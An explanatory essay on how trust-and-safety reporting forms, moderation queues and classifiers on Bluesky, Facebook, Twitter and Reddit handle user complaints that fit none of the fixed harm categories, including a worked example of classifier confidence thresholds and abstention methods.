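# Fixed harm categories in trust-and-safety systems and the complaints that fit none of them

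## How does a user's report travel from the form to a decision?

Technology companies use the term "trust and safety" for the work of protecting people who use an online service from abuse, fraud and other harm. Trust-and-safety staff write the service's rules, look for posts and accounts that break them, and decide how to respond. They cannot watch everything, so they rely on complaints from users. To complain, a user presses a "report" button, picks a reason from a menu, perhaps adds a few words, and submits the report.

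Academic writers more often use the term "content moderation". In *SoK*, a review of fourteen platforms and more than two hundred research papers, Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022) define moderation as "the governance mechanism that structures participation in an online community". They divide it into guidelines, methods for detecting violations, and enforcement. User reports belong to detection, alongside automatic filters. They write that a platform might delete a post as soon as enough people have flagged it, or might send flagged posts to human moderators.

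A large platform gets too many complaints to handle each one individually, so it sorts them with a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of named harms, often in two levels. "Harassment" might be on the upper level, with hate speech and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) below it. The code a user picks from the menu is called the report reason, and anything they write in their own words is the free text. Most menus also have a residual category, usually called "other", which is defined only as anything outside the named categories.

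The social network Bluesky is a good example because its app code, its report format and Ozone, the open-source tool moderators use to handle reports, are all public. With about 41 million users at the end of 2025, it is small compared with Facebook or YouTube, and larger companies may well handle reports differently.

### Three lists that need not match

In practice, a trust-and-safety system has at least three separate lists of harms. The form lists the reasons a user can pick. The written policies list the rules a moderator can enforce. The labels are the categories that a moderator, or a classifier (a program that sorts content), can attach to a post or an account.

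Bluesky's transparency report for 2025 (Bluesky, 2026) describes an internal framework that connects 39 report reasons with 16 policies and with labels such as "adult", "spam", "rude" and "threat". Users can choose whether the app hides content with a given label, blurs it behind a warning or shows it. Automated systems applied about 95% of the labels that year. Bluesky also sends every uploaded image and video to an outside company, Hive, and matches Hive's results to its own label categories. Some of the labels therefore depend on categories that Bluesky presumably did not write.

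| List | Who chooses from it | Bluesky's version | If a harm is missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options on the form | The person who complains | 39 report reasons | The reporter must settle for a neighbouring reason or "other", or give up |
| Written policies | The moderator, when taking something down | 16 policies | The moderator has no rule to enforce |
| Labels | Classifiers and moderators | Tags such as "adult", "rude" and "threat" | Automatic labelling passes over it, and users cannot filter it out |

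The framework connects these lists, but they are not identical. Bluesky takes down content under an intellectual property policy, but none of the 39 reasons on the form names intellectual property, and a person with a copyright complaint has to go to a separate page. Bluesky allows adult content if the person who posts it labels it, and the matching reason on the form is "Unlabeled Adult Content". Someone who objects to a correctly labelled pornographic post can therefore find an option that looks roughly right, even though no rule supports their complaint.

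Bluesky defines the label "rude" as covering posts that are disrespectful without constructive purpose but break no harassment policy. Its human moderators applied the label about 295,000 times in 2025. Elsewhere in the same document, the company attributes those labels to violations of "Respectful Discourse", which is one of its policies. The company's own account therefore doesn't clearly separate unpleasant posts that only get a label from posts that break a rule. Another label, "needs-review", doesn't describe a harm. Automated systems put it on accounts during spam attacks until a moderator can look at them.

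A platform's reporting form and its guidelines can also change at different times. When Bluesky expanded its form from 6 options to 39 in November 2025, the company said in *Updates to Our Moderation Process* (2025) that it was "not changing what's enforced". It had rewritten its guidelines a month earlier, and the new form was meant to match them.

A complaint can be missing from the form's options, the policies or the labels, and each gap has a different effect. Suppose a woman finds that a stranger runs an account of daily tributes to her dead brother, full of memories of a friendship that never existed. The stranger uses his own name, so this is hardly impersonation. He insults nobody and asks for no money. If the form has no option for this but a policy covers it, a moderator who reads her explanation can still act. If the form has a plausible option but no policy forbids the conduct,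 her report will reach a suitable moderator but go no further. If the labels have no entry for it, a moderator may still remove this account, but the automatic labelling will not pick out the next one. If all three lists omit her complaint, the only record of it in the system is the sentence or two she typed.

### What the form collects

According to *com.atproto.moderation.create_report*, a page of documentation for programmers, a user's report on Bluesky must include a reason type and a subject. The reason type is the "broad category of violation", and the subject is the account or post in question. The sender may also include up to 20,000 characters of free text, in a field confusingly called "reason", and the name of the app that sent the report. The moderation service replies with a report number and a time. The sender must also be logged in, according to Bluesky's *com.atproto.moderation.createReport*.

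A report therefore must have a code but needs no free text. The free-text field was also added later. Bluesky's *Moderation in a Public Commons* explains that users' feedback during the private beta led the company to add an optional "context" field, to help moderators understand cases that depend on context.

On the current form, as Connected Places describes it, the user chooses a broad category and then a specific reason within it. The 39 reasons fall into seven groups (violence, sexual content, child safety, harassment, misleading content, rule-breaking and self-harm), each with its own "other", plus a general "other" outside the groups. That makes eight "other" reasons and 31 named ones. A moderator can at least tell roughly where to look from a report under the harassment group's "other", but not from one under the general "other".

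The code shows how the form treats someone who wants to explain. Bailey, in *New reporting flow*, a change to the Bluesky app from before the move to 39 reasons, built the form in three steps. The user picks a reason, and cannot submit without one. The user then picks a moderation service, because on Bluesky outside groups can run services of their own, and the app offers only those that accept the chosen reason. If no service accepts it, a warning appears, though a comment in the code notes that this should never happen in Bluesky's own app. In the last step there is a link to add more details, open to everyone whatever reason they picked. For a user who had picked "Other", the text box opened by itself. The box carried a limit of 300 characters, a small fraction of what the data format allows and about enough for three sentences. (The app also holds the "submit" step for at least a second,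 to "make it feel substantial".)

Newer code, written for the 39 reasons, groups the eight residual ones in a set, with a comment that these should optionally come with details. Bailey's version suggests that anyone may add details but that the text box appears automatically only for those who choose "other", though the comment could also be read as closing the box to everyone else. Even if anyone may write, the woman with the false tributes to her brother might choose "impersonation" as the nearest option, and would then have to notice a small link before she could explain that it isn't really impersonation. Reports filed under a reason that nearly fits are the ones that most need an explanation, and they probably don't get one.

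The reason can change before the report leaves the app. If the chosen moderation service accepts only the older, broader reasons, the newer code converts the user's choice from the list of 39 into one of those. A report of doxxing then goes out as a report of rude behaviour, and a report of eating-disorder content as a general violation of the rules. Reports under three of the child-safety reasons and the one for extremist content go only to Bluesky's own moderators.

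### From the report to a queue

What happens next depends on the moderation tool. Ozone used to be organised around accounts and posts, with reports attached to each. *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026), an announcement of 11 May from AT Protocol, the project behind the open protocol Bluesky runs on, introduced a workflow in which each report has its own status, owner and history. The workflow was still in beta and ran beside the older tools, so the announcement is good evidence of what Ozone permits but weaker evidence of what Bluesky's staff do with a given complaint.

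Routing, the step that sends a report to a particular team, follows fixed rules. An administrator creates a queue and chooses which report reasons and subject types it accepts. A report must match on both to enter the queue. A queue for spam accounts, for instance, takes reports that have the reason "spam" and concern an account. For posts and other records, the administrator can also filter by kind of record. Routing uses no other information, including the report's free text, so two reports with the same reason and the same sort of subject go to the same place even if their text describes very different problems.

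Each queue can include at most 25 report reasons. Bluesky's form has 39, so a team that wants to be sure of catching every report needs at least two queues that together cover all 39. Reports filed under the eight residual reasons reach a queue only if an administrator remembered to list those reasons.

When a report matches no queue, Ozone appears to keep it in an unassigned pool rather than delete it. *tools.ozone.queue.route_reports*, the documentation for Ozone's bulk-routing function, shows that the function returns the number of reports it assigned to a queue and the number left "unmatched". According to *QueryReportsQueryParams*, a page from an outside programming library for Ozone, a moderator can list unassigned reports by searching for queue number −1. Neither page states that unmatched reports end up in that list, but that is the obvious reading. If so, the report belongs to no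 team until somebody looks for it, or until an administrator creates a suitable queue and reruns the bulk routing, which handles up to 5,000 reports at a time. A moderator working from the full list of reports, with no queue selected, should also see it. AT Protocol mentions no default queue.

A report is "unmatched" if no queue accepts its reason, however exact that reason is. A report filed as "other" still goes to a queue, provided that one accepts "other" as a reason. Users choose "other" because of a gap in the taxonomy, while reports go unmatched because of the settings of one installation. A person who complains and hears nothing cannot tell which problem occurred.

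Muting can also hide reports from moderators. IFTAS's *Ozone (Bluesky) Moderation*, a guide to the older version of the tool, lists an action that mutes reports about an account for six hours to two days. Ozone's search omits muted reports unless the moderator asks for them. This makes sense when hundreds of people are reporting the same argument, but it would presumably also hide an unrelated complaint about the same account that arrived in those hours.

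ROOST's *Reports* states that Coop, the organisation's open-source review tool, sends any report that matches no routing rule to a default queue. Reports of child sexual abuse material skip the rules and go straight to a dedicated queue. Routing can also affect what a moderator can do about a report, because Coop lets administrators hide certain actions from the moderators of a queue. For example, they can prevent people doing a first pass from imposing a permanent ban. A misrouted report may therefore reach a moderator who understands it but cannot take the action it requires.

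On Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, the arrangement is simpler. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of those volunteers, describes a single moderation queue that collects both users' reports and items caught by an automatic rule-based filter. A complaint is therefore less likely to be sent to the wrong reviewer, but there are also no specialists to handle it.

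### What the moderator can do with it

According to Bluesky, a human moderator reviews what users report. For some reports, software acts first. When someone reports a list (a user-made collection of accounts), an automatic check can hide it immediately if it finds openly toxic language in the title or description.

In Ozone's new workflow a moderator who opens a report sees its reason, the full free text, a preview of the post or account, and any labels already on it. The overview page shows the free text too, cut short unless the moderator expands it. From there, AT Protocol gives the moderator these choices:

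- Close the report without acting on the post or account. The moderator can add a note, either internal or for the reporter.
- Attach a label, chosen from the service's labels.
- Take the post or account down, selecting a policy and a level of severity.
- Escalate the report, which flags it for senior review, with an optional note of explanation.

A moderator can also reopen a closed report or add notes at any point.

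For each report they act on, moderators have to translate the reason chosen on the form into a label or a policy. They can close or escalate a report without doing this, and those are the only options when a complaint matches no label and no policy. Closing takes less effort, because a case sent to senior staff without an explanation is unlikely to progress.

In the case of the false tributes, the moderator reads the woman's note and believes her. To take the account down, the moderator has to select a policy, and could perhaps stretch one of those on authenticity to fit. The man who runs the account would then have a violation on his record for a rule he arguably did not break. Bluesky gives violations a severity rating and adds them up towards suspension, and it plans to tell users in its notices which policy they broke and how close they are to the next penalty. If the moderator closes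 the report instead, it is recorded as closed under "other" and looks the same as a report sent by accident.

Ozone has no standard action for marking a report as a real harm that fits no category. A moderator could record this in an internal note. IFTAS also lists a tag function, which it describes as internal and unstructured, and a team could agree on a tag for such cases. The practice would be local to that team and would last only as long as people there remembered it.

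Two smaller features of the workflow affect unusual complaints. First, after labelling something or taking it down, a moderator can close the one report, all reports about the same subject, or only those with particular reasons. Closing all reports about the same subject is convenient when thirty people have reported one spammer, but it would also close a thirty-first report about a different problem with the account. Second, staff with the "triage" role can assign, escalate and close reports but cannot label or take anything down, so they must either close an unusual complaint or escalate it to a senior colleague.

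Bluesky says that reports which lead to no action are still useful, because patterns among them show where its policies need clearer wording and where users expect something different from the rules. This is plausible for complaints filed under the same reason. Ozone's statistics break reports down by queue and category, so a rise in impersonation reports will be visible on a chart. But false tributes to the dead have no category of their own, so a rise in them will go unnoticed unless someone reads the free text.

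### Why platforms keep the lists fixed

No large platform replaces the menu with a free-text box. Most of the good reasons for this appear in Bluesky's account of how its 16 policies and 39 reporting reasons fit together.

One use of report reasons is to divide the work among moderators. Bluesky uses them to send reports to specialised teams, so that a moderator can get to know fraud, harassment or intellectual property in depth. The company claims that this has made decisions faster and more nuanced, and the work less tiring. It offers no figures, but the logic is hard to fault. A specialist team needs some way to find its own cases among millions, and the reporter's choice of reason provides one without any extra work by the platform.

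Fixed categories also make decisions more consistent. Each policy has a severity level, from low to critical, that guides the penalty, so two moderators who file the same conduct under the same policy start from the same scale of penalties. If each moderator described the wrong in their own words instead, the outcome would depend much more on who picked up the report.

Fixed categories also make machine learning possible, or at least much easier. A classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted, and those examples are useful only if everyone used the same categories. The trained classifier is then tied to those categories. Singhal and colleagues note that such models can do significantly worse on material unlike what they learned from, and a new kind of harm would produce such material.

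Comparing reports from one year to the next requires stable categories, which Bluesky lost when it replaced its own. Its figures for 2025 combine reports from the old and new forms. The company had to convert the old reports using what it calls a rough mapping, in which "anti-social behaviour" became harassment and spam became a kind of misleading content. Any comparison across the change has to allow for that. This is an argument against revising a taxonomy often, even when the revision is an improvement.

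The last reason is legal, and it may now be the strongest. Bluesky's framework maps its policies to regulatory requirements in several countries, and the company cites those requirements as one reason for the longer form. The option for human trafficking, for example, reflects laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act. A company that must show a regulator how it handles a particular harm has much more incentive to give that harm its own option on the form than to add one for a harm that no law names.

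These arguments all support having a stable list, but they do not show that any particular list is complete. Bluesky does not claim that its own is. Its old and new forms both include an "Other" option, partly to catch what Bluesky calls "novel or hard-to-categorize harms".

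## What do people do when no option on the form fits?

A person whose complaint matches nothing on the form can pick the nearest option, pick "other", pick whatever seems most likely to get a response, or give up. Some people bypass the form by blocking the account or writing to the person who posted the content.

The platform can see directly that its list has a gap only when people pick "other". If they pick a named reason instead, either as the nearest fit or in the hope of a quicker response, their report looks like any other report of that harm until a moderator reads it. If they give up, the platform receives no report.

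### Facebook's photo reports

In 2011, engineers at Facebook noticed that most of the photos users reported showed nothing obviously offensive. The company wanted people to report photos that broke its rules, such as pictures of illegal drug use or graphic violence. Arturo Béjar, then a director of engineering at Facebook, described the discovery in a January 2012 NPR interview, *Facebook's Bejar Takes On Compassion Challenge*.

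His team regularly sat down with the staff who processed reports. They looked through photo after photo reported for violence, drug use or pornography and found nothing wrong with them. Then they noticed that the person who had sent the report was in the picture. Some of these people disliked how they looked. Others, especially young people, felt that someone was using the picture to bully them.

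According to Béjar, Facebook gave people in this position only two options. They could complain in the comments under the photo, which would draw all their friends' attention to it, or they could press "report". Reporting was more discreet, but the form offered no category for a bad photo of oneself. So people were, in his words, "using the available categories to let us know that they didn't like the photo". Facebook left the photos up because they broke no rule.

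These reports were literally false, but presumably hardly any of the senders believed that an unflattering snapshot was pornography. They wanted the photo gone and used the only private way to reach someone who could remove it. Someone who saw only the category totals might have concluded that Facebook had a serious pornography problem or many malicious users. The engineers worked out the real reason because they opened the photos and checked who had complained. They were also a bit lucky that the photos contained the clue. A moderator who opened the account with the false tributes would find affectionate posts about a dead man, and probably nothing to explain why anyone had reported them.

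Facebook responded by changing the form but not its rules. It now asked people who pressed "report" whether they were in the photo, and then whether they found it unflattering or thought it was harassing or bullying them. Most said they didn't like how they looked. In the first version, Facebook then gave them a box for a message to the person who had posted the photo, usually a friend. Most people left it blank. Béjar thought they didn't know how to handle that conversation.

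His team was by then talking to researchers at a Stanford centre that studies compassion, who told them that people respond differently once they recognise that somebody else is feeling an emotion. The engineers therefore put a default message in the box, which the sender could edit, and tried several versions. The version that worked was roughly "hey, I really don't like how I look in this photo". According to Béjar, most people felt comfortable sending that, most recipients took the photo down, and some apologised.

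Béjar gave no figures and was describing his own team's work, so "most" deserves some caution. Still, the approach dealt with a complaint outside the rules without asking a moderator to decide anything. Facebook added the complaint to the form and sent it to the person who could easily fix the problem. The approach depends on the poster being a friend who meant no harm, which Béjar said was the usual case.

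For bullying, Facebook made it easy to send the photo or post to a parent, teacher or friend who could help. Béjar's reason was that the company's reviewers often could not recognise bullying because they did not know the people involved. A message such as "you look great today" might be cruel to its recipient but look friendly to everyone else.

Two listeners who called NPR during the programme had problems that this approach did not solve. Janice, from Minneapolis, had been at a political event, although her workplace asked staff not to take part in such events. A stranger photographed her there, and she was soon tagged in the picture on Facebook. She contacted the stranger, who did not take it down. She then went to Facebook, where she felt she had to report the photo as indecent or rude "in order to get a response". It was still up when she called NPR.

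Béjar suggested talking to the person who had posted the photo. He also pointed out that users could approve tagged photos before they appeared on their profiles. Janice replied that everybody else could still see the picture and identify her. Béjar said that if the photo broke no rule, Facebook did not feel it was its place to remove it, and that the photographer had a right to keep it.

Susie, from Salt Lake City, said her brother-in-law kept posting pictures of her two-year-old son to about a thousand friends. She had asked him to stop and he had refused, so she was thinking of reporting the pictures. "There's no way for me to say, Facebook, hey, I'm uncomfortable," she said. Béjar again recommended talking to him.

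Janice was worried about her job, and Susie wanted a say in who saw her child. Neither was complaining about an unflattering photo, or obviously about bullying. The new form, as Béjar described it, had an option for the most common complaint that the old one had missed, but still none for theirs. Janice chose indecency because she thought Facebook would answer, not because it was the nearest option. Indecency has very little to do with being seen at a political event.

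### Overlapping categories and tactical choices

The photo case comes from an engineer who looked at reports after they arrived. Interviews with people who send reports give a better idea of what they were thinking when they chose an option.

*Shouting into the Void* (2023), a report by the writers' organisation PEN America and the technology non-profit Meedan, draws on interviews with nearly two dozen writers, journalists, online creators and specialists. Natalie Wynn, who makes the YouTube channel ContraPoints, gave the example of a comment that calls a trans woman a man. She could not tell whether to report it as hate speech or harassment. "I kind of don't know what to click," she said, so she just blocks the account instead of reporting it.

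Two of the listed options could cover the harm Wynn describes, but the platform still receives no report, just as if the harm were missing from the list. Several other interviewees believed that "bullying and harassment" meant repeated attacks, so they hesitated to report a single post, even though a single post can qualify under most platforms' rules. Misreading a category's name can therefore lead people to give up on a complaint that the taxonomy covers.

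Other people chose the category they thought was most likely to work. Leigh Honeywell, who runs Tall Poppy, a company that helps people deal with online abuse, described having to guess whether to report a post as an attack on a group or as a threat. She guessed that reporting it as a threat would work better, but that leaves out the hatred that makes the threat serious. Her example is a milder version of what Janice did, because the category is accurate but incomplete.

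When Facebook let her select only one category, Kristiana de Leon, a city council member in Washington state, would report the same post again under the others. Sometimes she sent about four reports and got one acknowledgement. She wondered whether there was a hierarchy she didn't know about, or whether a later report had cancelled the one she cared about most. Elizabeth Ballou, a video game writer, found that her reports to Twitter were leading to action less often, and she suspected that the company had marked her as an unreliable reporter.

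Meta, which owns Facebook, and TikTok both told PEN America that they check reported content against all their policies, whichever category the user picks. PEN America could not verify this. If it is true, much of the effort their users put into choosing a category is unnecessary, and the companies could say so on the form. Checking every policy would still not help Janice or Susie, whose complaints fell outside all of them.

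Some people don't report abuse because the form gives them nowhere to explain it. Corry Will, who makes educational science videos, described a post that was just a number. People who follow anti-trans abuse know that the number refers to suicide rates among trans people, but a moderator may not. Several interviewees said they might not bother to report coded abuse like this when they couldn't add context. The form may well offer a suitable category, such as hate speech, but choosing it gives the moderator almost none of the context they need.

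Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had all reported at least one post in the previous month. They generally decided from their own sense of right and wrong that a post ought to go, then looked for the closest category. Only a few had consulted the platform's guidelines. The paper's list of commonly chosen categories includes sexual harassment, impersonation, spam, nudity and racism, but not "Other". This is thin evidence that people avoid "Other", but it fits with what they said they were trying to do. Someone who has already decided that a post must come down will probably prefer a category that sounds like a violation.

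Several participants found the categories confusing, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to menus that do not cover every kind of misconduct. One woman wished she could press a single button, add a comment if she wanted, and leave the platform to work out which rule applied. Another had seen a post on Twitter claiming that a victim of sexual assault was lying. She thought it should come down, but she did not report it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion, so a better form would not have changed her mind.

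People also found ways to act outside the form. One participant preferred to message the poster politely first and report the post only if he got no reply. Another "liked" offensive posts because he thought they would then spread, attract more reports and force the platform to look at them, though anyone reading the data would presumably take his likes as approval.

These interview studies are too small to show how common any of these habits is. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had recently reported something, which excluded anyone who had given up reporting for good. Most of PEN America's interviewees had a professional reason to think about online abuse, so they may be more tactical than the average user.

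### Would a more detailed menu help?

An obvious remedy is to offer more options. In *What is a flag for?* (2016), the media scholars Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie argued that flags offer "a narrow vocabulary of complaint". Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, quote the phrase and summarise the argument that people object to posts for many complicated reasons, and that a flag has no room for those reasons or for how strongly people feel. If so, a more detailed menu should at least help people express their reasons.

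Shim and Jhaver tested this in May 2024 with 2,936 adults in the United States. Each participant read seven example posts, including a racist rant, a claim that drinking bleach prevents Covid and a link to a phishing site. They chose one to report and then filled in one of 54 versions of a reporting form, which the researchers assigned at random. The versions differed in four ways:

- The menu could be absent, offer nine broad categories, or require a broad category followed by a subcategory.
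- The site's guidelines could be absent, appear in brief, or appear with examples of posts that broke them.
- The form either had a text box or did not.
- The closing message could promise a human reviewer, promise an automated one, or mention neither.

Afterwards the participants rated the form from 1 to 7 on consistency (whether the platform would treat reports the same way whoever sent them), transparency (whether they could see enough of how the review worked) and voice (whether the form let them fully express their objections).

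| Version of the form | Consistency | Transparency | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No menu | 5.53 | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| Broad categories | 5.61 | 5.35 | 5.37 |
| Broad categories and subcategories | 5.48 | 5.27 | 5.30 |
| No text box | 5.54 | 5.27 | 4.94 |
| Text box | 5.55 | 5.33 | 5.67 |

The menu made very little difference. The researchers found no significant effect on any of the three ratings when they compared all three menus together, and only two small differences when they compared them in pairs. People with broad categories felt more able to express themselves than people with no menu, and they rated consistency higher than people who also had to pick a subcategory. Both gaps were less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The tests were one-sided, and both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test. Subcategories did not improve any of the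 ratings.

The text box had a much larger effect on voice, about 0.7 points, but did not change the ratings for consistency or transparency. People found a form with a box somewhat more demanding (3.86 against 3.66 on another seven-point scale), but they were no less willing to report something in future. Guidelines made the process seem more transparent, while information about the reviewer had no effect.

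Having a menu of either kind raised the voice rating by about a third of a point among people without a text box, but made no significant difference among people with one. A menu seems to make people feel heard mainly when they have no other way of saying what is wrong. This is a reason to show everyone the text box, which Bluesky's older form opened automatically only for people who picked "other".

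Shim and Jhaver measured how fair the form felt. The text box raised the voice rating even though no moderator acted on any of the reports, so a platform could probably get much the same improvement by adding a box and never reading it. The experiment was not designed to test whether free text leads to better decisions.

The experiment also provides only limited evidence about missing categories. The researchers deliberately made three of the seven posts hard to classify, so that either no category clearly fitted or several did. The most popular choice, picked by about 30% of participants, was one of these three, a post that advertised a sexual video of a woman and used a racial slur. But the averages combine all participants, whichever post they chose, so they don't isolate the people who had trouble finding a category. All seven posts also broke rules that are common on real platforms,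 and nobody in the study had a complaint like Janice's.

When the researchers asked for suggestions, 90 people wanted to select more than one reason, and 45 wanted a wider choice of categories. The detailed menu had helped little, but its extra options were mostly finer divisions of familiar harms. For example, it split hate speech into seven kinds, which is no use to somebody whose complaint has nothing to do with hate speech. Letting people select several reasons would help Honeywell and de Leon, whose complaints fitted more than one category, but probably not someone whose complaint fits none.

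### Twitter's "symptoms-first" form

In December 2021, Twitter announced that it was testing a new reporting form with a small group of users in the United States. The form asked people what had happened, and Twitter then tried to identify which rule the tweet had broken, a task the old form had left to the user. The company called this "symptoms-first" and compared it to a doctor asking a patient with a broken leg where it hurts instead of expecting a diagnosis.

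Part of the reasoning was that people often report something just after it has upset them, which is a bad time to ask them to interpret a policy. Renna Al-Yassini, a design manager on the project, also said that the "vast majority" of what people reported fell in a grey area that did not meet the specific criteria for a violation, though she gave no number. If she was right, Twitter had much the same problem in 2021 that Béjar's team had found at Facebook ten years earlier, but with every kind of report, not just photos.

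After the user had described the problem, Twitter would suggest a rule that the tweet might have broken and ask whether that was right. If the user said no, the company would treat this as a sign of a gap in its reporting system. Fay Johnson, a director of product management, hoped that the answers would reveal "unknown unknowns", including new problems that Twitter did not yet have a rule for. Asking users to confirm the rule was probably the best idea in the redesign, because it let them object to a wrong category before the report went in. On an ordinary form, somebody who settles for the wrong category leaves no sign of having done so.

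The form Twitter released to everyone in June 2022, on the web and on phones, was less open than the comparison with a doctor suggests. According to MobileSyrup, its first question was whether the user had received hate, been harassed, been threatened with violence or been shown content about self-harm. These are also categories of harm, but broader and in plainer language. Janice would have had to choose between them before Twitter suggested anything. PEN America, which praised the redesign, noted that users could add context and pick a different category if they disagreed with Twitter's suggestion. Someone whose complaint fit no category would still have had to describe the real problem in the context field.

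Engadget reported at the launch that, according to Twitter, the new form had produced 50% more "actionable reports" since testing began. Twitter presumably meant reports it could act on under its rules. The increase is hard to interpret without the total number of reports. Many people with valid complaints may have been choosing the wrong rule or abandoning the old form. Or the new form may have been easier to use, so that people sent more reports of every kind and the share Twitter could act on did not change.

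The measure also leaves out the complaints that Johnson hoped to discover. A report of a harm for which Twitter had no rule would not be actionable, however clearly the user described it, so the 50% figure doesn't show how many such reports the new form collected. How often people rejected the rule that Twitter suggested, and what they wrote when they did, would better show whether the form revealed gaps in the rules.

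Elon Musk bought Twitter later in 2022, cut its trust-and-safety teams heavily and then renamed it X. In 2023, PEN America thought it was unclear whether the new reporting process would survive. Shim and Jhaver describe X's form as a series of steps that gather information about what is inappropriate in a post. This could describe either the 2022 design or an ordinary menu of rules and sub-rules, so it doesn't show whether the 2022 design survived.

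## How do classifiers and reviewers sort a complaint that fits no category?

Ozone routes a report by the reason the user picked and ignores the free text. A platform could instead have a classifier choose the category from the free text, the reported post or both. Most classifiers are closed-set, meaning they assign every input to one of a fixed set of labels. A complaint about an unlisted harm therefore gets the label of a listed one, unless the designers have built in a way to leave it unlabelled.

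### From a sentence to a label

Suppose the woman whose brother died writes, "A stranger posts every day about being my brother's friend. They never met." A typical classifier would process this in five steps:

1. A neural network turns the text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. For each label, the classifier multiplies the numbers in the vector by a set of weights and adds up the results. This gives one score per label. The weights come from training on examples that people have already labelled.
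3. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If label $k$ has the score $z_k$, its probability is $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
4. The classifier selects the label with the highest probability.
5. If that probability reaches a confidence threshold, the report gets the label. Otherwise it goes to "other" or to a human reviewer.

With four labels and some invented scores, the result might look like this:

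| Label | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| Harassment | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Spam | −1.0 | 0.04 |
| Self-harm | −1.5 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier files the report as impersonation, although the stranger uses his own name.

If we subtract 5 from every score, impersonation gets −3 and the others even less. All four labels now look like poor matches, but their probabilities don't change, because the subtraction cancels out in the formula. Softmax only compares the labels with each other. The 0.77 correctly indicates that impersonation fits much better than harassment, spam or self-harm, but it isn't evidence that impersonation fits well.

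Training can make this worse. Every training example has a correct label on the list, and training rewards the model for giving that label almost all the probability. The model therefore learns to push the scores apart, but not to detect complaints that fit no label. Doubling every score in the table, for example, would raise the probability of impersonation to 0.95.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested a similar problem by removing the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. The six models tested stayed nearly as confident as before. Adding "none of the above" barely helped, because the models gave it a probability close to zero and chose the most plausible wrong answer.

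*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) reports a comparable test on text with "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. When no option was correct, two of them, Jev and Liquid d1, answered every time. Their average confidence ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, so some of these wrong answers would pass any threshold a platform was likely to set.

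People can presumably reject a list easily when every option is absurd, but find it much harder when several options nearly fit, as they often do in a harm taxonomy. For example, someone with an unusual complaint about an account will usually find that harassment, impersonation or privacy comes fairly close.

### What a stricter threshold costs

The obvious response is to raise the threshold. A worked example shows what this involves, though all its numbers are invented.

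A platform receives 100,000 reports, of which 2,000 concern a harm that is not on its list. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the classifier confidently mislabels 1,400 (70%) of these and sends the other 600 to "other". It also sends 4,900 (5%) of the 98,000 reports about listed harms to "other", because some are badly written or fall between two categories. Of the 5,500 reports now in "other", about 11% concern the unlisted harm.

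| Threshold | New harm, misfiled | New harm, in "other" | Familiar harms, in "other" | Size of the pile | New harm's share of the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 200 | 980 | 1,180 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 1,400 | 600 | 4,900 | 5,500 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 800 | 1,200 | 19,600 | 20,800 | 6% |
| 0.97 | 300 | 1,700 | 44,100 | 45,800 | 4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 keeps another 600 reports from being misfiled, but reviewers have to read 15,300 more reports, or about 25 for each one correctly filed. Raising it further to 0.97 means reading 50 more for each additional report kept from misfiling. At two minutes a report, reviewers need about 183 hours at a threshold of 0.7 and 693 hours at 0.9. Few managers would approve the extra 510 hours to look for a harm they don't yet know exists.

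The last column could also mislead someone choosing a threshold. A team that wanted the highest share of new-harm reports in the "other" pile would choose 0.5, where the classifier misfiles nine out of ten reports about that harm, more than at any other setting.

Even so, reviewers are much more likely to find the new harm in "other" than anywhere else. At 0.7, the 1,400 misfiled reports are spread among 94,500 with ordinary labels, so only about 1.5% of the reports a reviewer sampled from that group would involve the new harm. Reviewers might still not spot a pattern in the 600 reports in "other".

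The example assumes that the classifier is less confident about the new harm than about familiar ones. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested how far moderators could rely on such confidence values in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They measured how many decisions a model made with a confidence of at least 0.8, and how often those decisions were right. In several of their settings, the confidence of one model, Jev, was useful for choosing what a person should review, but it wasn't consistently calibrated (a calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8). The confidence of a second model, Laya, was less useful for finding errors.

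Good calibration wouldn't solve the problem, because a platform has to check calibration on reports whose correct label it knows. For an unlisted harm, every named label is wrong, so even those assigned with a confidence of 0.8 are never correct.

### Other ways to leave a report unlabelled

A classifier can abstain, which means it assigns no label when its confidence is too low. The simplest way to do this is with a confidence threshold. Conformal prediction is a more careful method that uses the model's probabilities to build a set of labels large enough to include the right one in, say, 99% of cases. The system uses the label if the set contains only one, and a person can decide if it contains several.

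This can fail badly even with an accurate model. CLINC150, a dataset that Larson and colleagues published in 2019, is a standard test for sorting requests into 150 intents, or things a person might want done. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) found that Jev's first choice on CLINC150 was right 92.6% of the time. But Jev gave the correct intent a probability of zero on 1.8% of the examples used to set up the conformal method. The method allowed for only 1%, so it could keep its guarantee only by putting all 150 intents in every set. A system that used it would have sent every request to a person. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, according to Munot, which may explain some of the zeros.

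The guarantee also covers only complaints that resemble the examples used to set up the method. If all of those examples had a correct label on the list, the guarantee doesn't cover a complaint that no label fits.

Another approach is to train the model on an "other" class, using old reports that reviewers had put there. This should work for kinds of reports the platform has seen before, such as accidental reports and complaints about the app. But the reports in this class have in common only that they fit no other category, so the model can only learn what past examples looked like. The sentence about the dead brother probably looks more like past reports of impersonation than like complaints that the app keeps crashing.

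CLINC150 became a benchmark for this problem because it includes out-of-scope requests, which match none of its 150 intents. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a version of the CLINC150 test set with 4,500 ordinary requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. It also notes that two earlier studies, which used language models to group the requests, discarded the out-of-scope ones. Discarding them simplifies the experiment, but the results then don't show how the models handle requests that fit no category.

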